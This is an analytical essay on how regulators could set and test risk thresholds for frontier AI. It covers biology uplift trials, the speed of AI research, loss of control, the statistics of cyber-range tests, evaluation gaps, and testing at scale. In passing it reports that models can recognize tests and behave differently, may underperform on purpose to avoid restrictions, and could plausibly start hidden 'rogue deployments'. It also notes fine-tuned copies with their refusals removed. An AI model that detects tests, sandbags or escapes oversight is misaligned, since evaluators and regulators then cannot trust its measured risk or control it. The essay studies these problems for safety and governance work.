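The best public evidence on practical skill comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 76 had only internet access, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together represent part of the work of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

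Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or with AI more than doubling it.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In the cell culture task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the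 main comparison.

The low completion rates are the trial's main weakness. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so "no significant difference" is a poor summary of what AI contributed. The firmer finding is that 73 of 77 novices failed even with eight weeks and the best models of the time. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

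The result can't be applied to the models of late 2026. The newest models available to participants were GPT-5, which came out six weeks into the eight-week trial, and Claude Opus 4.1, which they could use for only the last few days. People have since had more practice with AI, and developers have built tools specifically for biology. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so the trial did not test whether anyone could carry out a whole project alone.

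Even with a precise multiplier, a regulator could not estimate expected deaths without knowing the chance of an attack without AI. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by a factor of 2.6, the top of the trial's range. The model adds 16 expected deaths a year if the chance without AI is 1 in 100,000, and 16,000 if it is 1 in 100.

### How companies decide without an estimate

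Anthropic has two biological and chemical thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns help to better-resourced groups, and weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold, so it applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. It classified Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview the same way in April 2026. By then it had been studying the question for a year, but according to Anterola and colleagues, it still wrote in the documentation for Opus 4.7 that it was "hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold."

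Doubt matters little at the lower threshold, because Anthropic applies the safeguards anyway, but the company handles it differently at the higher one. It described ruling out the higher threshold as "less clear" for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but concluded that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had not crossed it. It also acknowledged that, read literally, the threshold's wording would already cover Opus 4.7 and many other models. It considered that this reading did not reflect the risks it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the text. A company can do this with its own policy, but if a regulator let developers reinterpret a legal limit after testing, the limit would do little to constrain them.

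In Anthropic's trials with experts, plans written with Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as plans written without it. For Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall could both be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognized that it was being tested.

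OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, treating both as having "High" biological capability without definitive evidence. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. These verdicts don't show which model is more dangerous, because the companies define their thresholds differently. OpenAI, for instance, measures a model's help against that of tools available in 2021.

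### A threshold for the speed of AI research

A model that automates AI research can be dangerous without hurting anyone directly, because its successors may arrive before people have prepared defenses or learned how to control them. That would make every other risk from AI worse. Because no single chain of events leads from faster research to harm, Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on the rate of progress instead of expected harm. They propose that extra measures apply once a model has made AI progress at least five times faster than its past trend for at least three months.

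They took these figures from companies' own frameworks. OpenAI's threshold is roughly a fivefold speedup sustained for several months, and Anthropic's is two years' worth of progress in one year. If "several months" means three, both amount to one extra year of progress:

$$(5-1)\times 0.25\text{ years} = (2-1)\times 1\text{ year} = 1\text{ year}$$

Applying the threshold takes three steps. The regulator measures each model's ability with an index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, fits a trend to a fixed period in the past, and compares recent progress with it. If *C* is a model's score, *t* its release date and *r*₀ the slope of the old trend, the threshold is crossed when

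$$\frac{C_{\text{new}}-C_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}}-t_{\text{old}}} \geq 5\,r_0$$

for two models from the same company released at least three months apart. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 44 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was about 16. Progress had therefore sped up by a factor of 2.7, well short of five.

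The same test works with time horizons, the measure published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. METR's earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. Measured against that, progress has sped up by a factor of

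$$\frac{7}{3.6} \approx 1.9$$

Horizons would have to double every six weeks to reach a factor of five. But according to the post, the faster growth, about tenfold a year, began around 2024. If the regulator used 2024 as its baseline year, as OpenAI's framework does, the current pace could count as normal, and horizons would then have to double about every three weeks to cross the threshold.

### Whether a steady trend would escape

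Progress could be dangerously fast without ever breaking its trend. Anterola and colleagues partly answer this objection by fixing the baseline period. If a regulator refitted the trend every year, each acceleration would become part of the next baseline, and the measured speedup could stay small while the pace kept rising.

A fixed baseline doesn't help when progress is fast but steady. If time horizons kept growing tenfold a year, in three years they would go from 27 hours to 27,000 hours, which is about 13 years of full-time work. Measured against the seven-month trend, the speedup would still be 1.9 on the last day, and the threshold would never apply. The two companies' definitions also stop being equivalent in this case. A company that made steady progress at twice its old rate would meet Anthropic's definition after a year but could continue indefinitely without meeting OpenAI's.

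A regulator could close this gap by limiting the total extra progress since the baseline period. At 1.9 times the old pace, a company would gain 0.9 extra years of progress each year, so it would reach a limit of one extra year after about 13 months. Adding an ordinary capability threshold would also work, because it depends on how capable a model is, regardless of how quickly it got there.

Time horizons are better suited to measuring how fast AI capabilities are growing than how capable a given model is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make individual horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that affects all models equally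 does not change the estimated growth rate.

However, the same proportional growth in time horizons can reflect different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A baseline measured over the easier range would overstate the pace of progress and make later acceleration look smaller than it was.

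The tasks are also a selective sample. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. METR's November tests included work that takes more judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest. A rate threshold can still work with some of this bias, because it needs only the change in ability. It would mislead if models were improving quickly on checkable tasks but slowly on the judgments that limit research.

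### Anthropic and its own line

These problems arose in practice in November 2026. Anthropic had said in its August risk report that its models had not yet reached the point of making two years of progress in one year, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company examining internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

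If the legal limit were a factor of two, Anthropic would be within it on the central estimate of 1.9 but over it on the upper estimate of 2.8. If the limit were five, Anthropic would be within it on both. These estimates also depend on the baseline, and METR acknowledged that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. If the normal pace were 25% faster than METR's baseline, the central estimate would fall to about 1.5.

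In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

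Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

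The fivefold figure, which comes from OpenAI's framework, also isn't tied to a level of harm. Nobody has shown that the risk becomes unacceptable at a fivefold speedup or that a threefold one is safe. A rate threshold lets a regulator act without estimating harm, but it can't be compared with a limit in deaths or dollars.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. The method for cyberattacks subtracts the harm that would happen without AI. For loss of control, that baseline is zero because there would be no AI systems to lose control of, so all of the risk is marginal risk. A model can't multiply a baseline of zero, so analysts have to estimate the absolute probability of an event that has never happened.

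One way to estimate the risk of catastrophe from loss of control would be to multiply the chances that a model is able to escape control, that it tries, that nobody stops it in time and that catastrophe follows. Tests give some evidence about ability and monitoring, but very little about what follows an escape. If each of the four probabilities could be ten times higher or lower than the best guess, and the errors were independent and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product could be 100 times higher or lower. A central estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year would then range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100.

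METR's first Frontier Risk Report, the most thorough recent assessment, contains no such estimate. It covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment," a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). "Plausibly" could mean a chance of 5% or 50%, and a minimal deployment is far less serious than a catastrophe.

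Some researchers have looked for ways to quantify such risks. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts AI risks into broad bands of likelihood instead of giving exact probabilities. Broad bands are honest about uncertainty, but they don't help when a legal limit falls inside one. Other researchers start from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and assign a probability to each claim in it. Suppose the argument needs ten independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that at least one is false is

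$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

To bring that below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need to be about 99.999% sure of every claim. Few claims about how a new model will behave could warrant that much confidence.

Incidents may eventually supply some of the missing data. METR has investigated how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face breach, and similar investigations can show how often agents exceed their limits and how soon people notice. But frequency is hard to estimate from only a few incidents. If a regulator recorded one such incident in a year, the true average could be anywhere from one every 40 years to more than five a year. Even with a precise rate, an analyst would still have to estimate how many escapes would lead to a catastrophe.

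## How far a test result can be trusted

The harm estimates for cyberattacks are based partly on test results, so an error in a test affects the number a regulator compares with the limit. A result can mislead if testers ran the test too few times, didn't bring out the model's best performance, or used a test that differs from what people do with the model outside the laboratory. Running a test more times reduces only the error due to chance.

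### What ten attempts can show

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. A human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. AISI usually gives each model ten attempts.

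Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the whole network in 2 of 10 attempts. The observed success rate is 20%, but a model with a true rate of either 10% or 40% would also succeed exactly twice in ten attempts more than 10% of the time. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result, and for 2 of 10 it runs from 3% to 56%. At the lower end, two or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

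| Model | Range | Full completions | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
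| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

AISI first reported that Mythos Preview completed one range in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of the model. This difference alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable versions could differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

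Chance is a much smaller problem for the latest results. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short.

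However, all of those runs attacked the same network. The interval from 74% to 100% estimates how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed if AISI ran Zero Energy again, not what share of company networks it could break into. A hundred more runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the model performs on other networks. To measure that, testers would need many different test networks, each of which takes months to build.

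### A trigger that any single success sets off

Anterola and colleagues propose basing a common minimum threshold on The Last Ones. Extra safeguards would apply once a model's rate of full completion is "distinguishable from zero." To prevent one lucky run from deciding the outcome, they require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero and the number of attempts to be fixed in advance.

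This requirement doesn't do what they want. A model with a true rate of zero would never complete the range, so one completion rules out zero however many attempts the model had. With one success in *n* attempts, the lower end of the interval is

$$L = 1 - 0.975^{1/n}$$

which comes to 0.25% for 10 attempts and 0.0025% for 1,000. It is never zero, so the rule applies after any success and never without one. The rule also becomes stricter as the number of attempts grows. A model with a true rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of setting it off in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100, so a developer would prefer the smallest test the regulator accepts.

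The rule needs a reference rate above zero so that chance results are less likely to trigger it. If the lower end of the confidence interval had to exceed 5%, a model would need three completions in ten attempts, since two give a lower end of 2.5% and three give 6.7%. Axios and Anterola et al. reported 2 completions in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5, but AISI later reported 3 in 10, so whether the model needed extra safeguards would depend on which count the regulator used.

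A reference rate also makes it easier to miss a capable model. A model with a true completion rate of 20% would get three or more completions in ten attempts only about a third of the time. With 50 attempts, the rule would require seven completions, which the same model would reach about 90% of the time and a model exactly at the 5% reference rate only about 1% of the time.

One success can still be good evidence that a model has an ability. No model gets through a 32-step attack by luck, and Anterola and colleagues note that none had completed the range before 2026. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so once in ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written by UK AISI and the U.S. government's AI testing center, concluded from this that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once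 it has access.

That conclusion is sound, and an attacker may need only one success. At a true rate of 10%, 22 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success, provided nobody noticed the failures. A regulator could therefore keep the one-success rule as a simple check that an ability exists and drop the confidence interval, which adds nothing to that check. A reference rate is more useful when the frequency of success matters, as in an estimate of annual harm.

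### What an absence of failures can show

Regulators will often want to establish that something is rare, such as a safeguard letting a dangerous request through. If it never happens in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). A treatment that has harmed none of 30 patients could still harm one in ten. The approximation is good for large *n*. For ten trials the exact bound is 26%. The table gives a higher figure, 31%, because only the 26% bound puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.

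Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on The Last Ones as below 5%, based on no completions in ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could still be 20%. AISI would have needed about 60 attempts without a completion to support a bound of 5%. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on the harder Zero Energy range cost $168, so 60 runs at that price would cost about $10,000, which is little compared with months of work building a range.

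Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without one, and showing that it happens less than once in a billion takes about three billion. At $168 per trial, the first would cost about $500 million and the second about $500 billion. Short questions to a chatbot are far cheaper than a 15-hour attack, so a developer could realistically ask three million of them. But if one answer were dangerous, the developer would need about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same one-in-a-million bound.

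Software engineers reached this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that nobody could test software for long enough to show that it would fail as rarely as aircraft require. Running several versions side by side did not solve the problem, because nobody could show that the versions would fail independently.

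Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the point in terms of what an observer should believe. Suppose a program has run for *t* hours without failing and there is no other evidence about it. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is then about

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

After a program runs for a year without failing, the chance that it will run for a second year without failing is only about 50%. Confidence that it will run for a billion hours without failing would require either far more than a billion hours of testing or other strong evidence, such as a mathematical proof about the code. Aviation regulators require a software development process that gets stricter as the consequences of failure get worse, and they don't ask manufacturers to calculate a probability for software errors. The limit of one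 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is therefore not a precedent for measuring software's reliability that precisely.

Researchers have tried to estimate rare behavior in AI models before it happens. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful response to each query, including probabilities too small to show up in a few samples. They measured how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added queries, then extended the trend to larger numbers of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

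If that held generally, a few million test queries could provide evidence about a few billion real ones. But the method assumes that users will send much the same mix of queries as the testers did. An attacker searches for wording that works, and the trend could miss a rare trigger unlike anything in the test sample.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared other methods on small models. The more accurate one searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects its estimate for that search. It beat ordinary sampling, but the task was to estimate how often a model would produce a particular next word, which is much simpler than predicting an hours-long attack. These methods can already help developers find weaknesses and compare models, but they can't yet support a legal claim that a failure happens less than once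 in a billion uses.

### The budget is part of the test

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testers usually cap how many tokens a model may use in one attempt, and the cap can decide the result. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a cap below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. If AISI had set the cap at 10 million, every model would have scored zero, including the version of Mythos Preview that succeeded in six of ten attempts.

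A low token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that models use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. In AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks, about 8% were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the longest task that leading models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. An AISI study that used methods similar to those of the security company Irregular found that newer models gained more from larger budgets than older models did.

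McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how widely this holds on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They raised the compute budget, let models submit answers repeatedly, and had models summarize their earlier work when they ran short of memory.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
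|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and those for programming were small partly because the budgets were already large. In medicine, even 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. The researchers also examined AISI's results on 71 hacking tasks, where all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. A budget that is large enough for medical questions may therefore be far too small for hacking.

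A model's score also depends on whether it gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when testers told the models whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they didn't. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, so a realistic hacking test should give the model this information.

These results mean a capability threshold is incomplete unless it specifies a token budget. Anterola and colleagues set theirs at 100 million tokens per attempt and would also hold the surrounding software constant. This would let a regulator compare models fairly, but the result still wouldn't show the most a model can do. They cite gains of up to 59% on The Last Ones when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of leveling off.

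The test budget is better based on what an attacker could afford than on what testers find convenient. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, an attempt with 100 million tokens would cost about $230. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, described earlier, each criminal group earns about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. A group that spent 1% of that on attacks with a similar model could pay for about 90 such attempts. As prices fall, the same money will buy more tokens, so a law might do better to state the budget in dollars and have the regulator review it regularly.

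AISI is working on another approach, which it calls a minimum informative budget. Testers would keep raising the cap until the model stopped solving harder tasks. Under a legal threshold, a developer whose model was still improving at the cap would have to continue testing or treat the score as a lower bound.

The token budget also affects measurements of progress. For models from the past year, AISI's trend for hacking ability is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. So a threshold based on the speed of progress, like those proposed for automated AI research, would also need a fixed budget.

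Computing power is only one part of capability elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Better supporting software, further training or an expert working alongside the model could also raise the score. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker on Zero Energy, and it described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling," according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

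### When models outgrow a test

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test range, and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used the range, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had failed every attempt. If a regulator had set a threshold at a 50% success rate, no model would have approached it before two passed it completely.

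A test on which the best models score close to 100% is saturated. It still identifies weaker models, but it can't rank the strongest or show how far beyond a limit they are. AISI's shorter hacking tasks have the same problem. The newest models solve nearly all the longest tasks in this group even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. With a higher cap, their success rates would be too high for AISI to calculate how long a task they can handle. AISI has kept the low cap partly for this reason and partly to compare models over time, so its results understate what current models can do.

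Partial scores make saturation less abrupt. Anterola and colleagues list tests on The Last Ones in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps, Opus 4.6 completed 16 and Mythos Preview 22. By July, the leading U.S. models averaged 28.5. Full completions rose from none to six in ten within a few months, but the average number of steps completed had already been rising. A regulator who tracked that average would have had some warning, though the last few steps of an attack may be much harder than the first.

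### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with contributions from more than 100 experts and support from over 30 countries and international organizations, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. Benchmark scores don't reliably predict how models behave in use, and testers can't anticipate every way people will use them. In one medical study cited in the report, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

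Cyber ranges are easier than real networks in several ways. The Last Ones has no defenders, doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms, and contains a deliberate attack route. Zero Energy has automated security software and stricter access controls, but no security team to respond to intruders. AISI also switched off a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

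Other features could make the range harder to attack than a real network. The models worked without internet access or human help, and the range had none of the neglected old systems that attackers often exploit. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But given the security he commonly sees, he thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

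*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that useful tests now need people defending the network. Such tests are more complex and expensive, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. Testers who used a different team for each run would need more runs to separate the model's ability from the team's. If they used one team throughout, the result would apply mainly to organizations with similar defenders.

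A single score can also hide inconsistency. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly on a single try. If testers repeated and reworded each question, there might be only 80 that the model gets right every time.

Which of these measures matters depends on what the test is for. When testers measure a dangerous ability, the model's best result matters most, because an attacker can discard failures and try again. But a safeguard has to work consistently. If a filter blocked 95% of dangerous requests as first worded but blocked all versions of only 80% of the requests, an attacker who rephrased could get an answer to 20% of them instead of 5%.

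AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly. Such a model might misbehave in 1% of real cases but recognize 90% of tests and behave well in all of those. Testers would then see a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate, and running millions of trials would only make them more confident in the wrong number. If the model recognized every test, the rule of three would give a tight bound, but only on its failure rate in tests.

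The same problem can affect tests of ability, since a model might do worse on purpose when it recognizes that a high score would lead to restrictions. Testers can make tests more realistic and compare the results with how the model behaves in real use. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's website, recommends testing throughout a model's life for similar reasons. But the best evidence about real use arrives only after release, when people are already exposed to the risk. A developer could limit that exposure by releasing the model to a small group first and watching how it behaves.

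### Declaring what a test assumes

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind their safety evaluations. It identifies three main assumptions for an existing model: that the developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test couldn't do the dangerous task in some other way, and that the testers have brought out the model's full ability. Outside experts would review the developer's reasons, and the regulator could stop development or some releases if the reasons were inadequate.

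Predictions about future models need further assumptions. Developers often plan to watch for early warning signs and add protections before a dangerous ability appears. This works only if the signs appear before the ability does and leave enough time to act. That is hard to rely on for hacking, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about misuse, at least for existing models. Testers need only find what human attackers would find, and a developer can give them advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently justify the equivalent assumptions about AI systems acting on their own. Such a system might find a way to cause harm that no human tester had thought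 of, or deliberately do badly on the test.

Declaring the assumptions would be a small burden on developers. In its account of Zero Energy, AISI already states that the safeguards were off, that nobody was defending the network and that the models started with more access than AISI intended. AISI also gives the number of runs and what they cost. If every developer provided the same information, a regulator could see that a score of zero came from ten attempts at 10 million tokens and ask for more testing.

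Stopping development whenever an assumption lacks support is a much bigger step. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart would require the assumptions to hold "with very high probability." They say nobody can currently meet that standard for autonomous AI, so applying it strictly would halt much of frontier development regardless of the test results. A less drastic rule would count the uncertainty against the developer. For example, if a developer could not show that its testers had used a large enough budget, the regulator could assume that the model would do better with a larger one and raise its upper estimate of the risk.

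## What it would take to apply a threshold to every model

A threshold for every AI model would cover far more models than anyone could test thoroughly. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models published on the platform in late October 2026. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in about the first seven months of the year, or about 2,500 a day. These counts exclude models that companies keep on their own servers.

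*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running nine models once on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000, or about $4,400 per model. Running every test eight times to measure consistency would raise the cost per model to about $36,000. At these prices, testing every model on Hugging Face would cost about $14 billion with one run per test and well over $100 billion with eight.

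That would pay only for benchmark scores. A full safety evaluation also needs specialists, trials with people and attempts to break the safeguards, all of which take time. The laboratory trial with novices lasted eight weeks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered only four companies, and the assessment began in February and was published in May. Even if each team could finish one model a day, keeping up with new uploads would take 2,500 teams.

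### What counts as a model

Only a minority of those three million entries are original models. Many are altered copies of a few well-known ones, and some only recognize speech or forecast a series of numbers. A law would have to specify which changes turn a copy into a new model that must be checked against the threshold separately.

A new training run is the clearest case, but even one run produces many versions of a model. The research group EleutherAI saved 154 snapshots of each of the 16 models in its Pythia series, 2,464 in all, so that others could study how the models changed during training. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a warning that testing every snapshot can cost more than training the model.

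Compression stores a model's weights less precisely. This usually makes the model slightly worse, but it lets more people run the model because it can run on cheaper hardware. People other than the original developer often do the compressing. Qwen's own team published 54 of the 28,531 copies of Alibaba's Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, can add an ability or remove a safeguard. In late October, four of the top 30 models on Hugging Face's trending list had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, labels for copies altered to stop them refusing requests.

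A developer can also change what a model can do by giving it different tools, without changing its weights. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, one agent scored 28.5% at a cost of $2,828, while another scored 57.6% at a cost of $1,686. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, tools and budget.

The number of models a law covers depends heavily on these definitions. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen as of August. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on where to draw the boundary around a system made of several companies' components, and no standard way to list what it depends on. They also warn that developers may exploit definitions to escape regulation.

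A regulator could avoid most of this by judging families of models. Testers would take the original model, switch off its safeguards, fine-tune it for the dangerous task and give it good tools. If it stayed below the limit, the result would also apply to copies, unless someone trained them further than the testers had or gave them much better tools. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts only about 1,500 mainline open language models. At $36,000 each, benchmark tests for all of them would cost about $54 million. But testers would have to anticipate what thousands of strangers might do to a model, and someone who combined two models might get abilities that neither had alone.

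### One limit, different depths of testing

A single limit doesn't require equally thorough tests for every model. All cars are subject to the same speed limit, although the police measure the speed of only a few. A regulator could put every model through a cheap screen and fully evaluate only those it flags.

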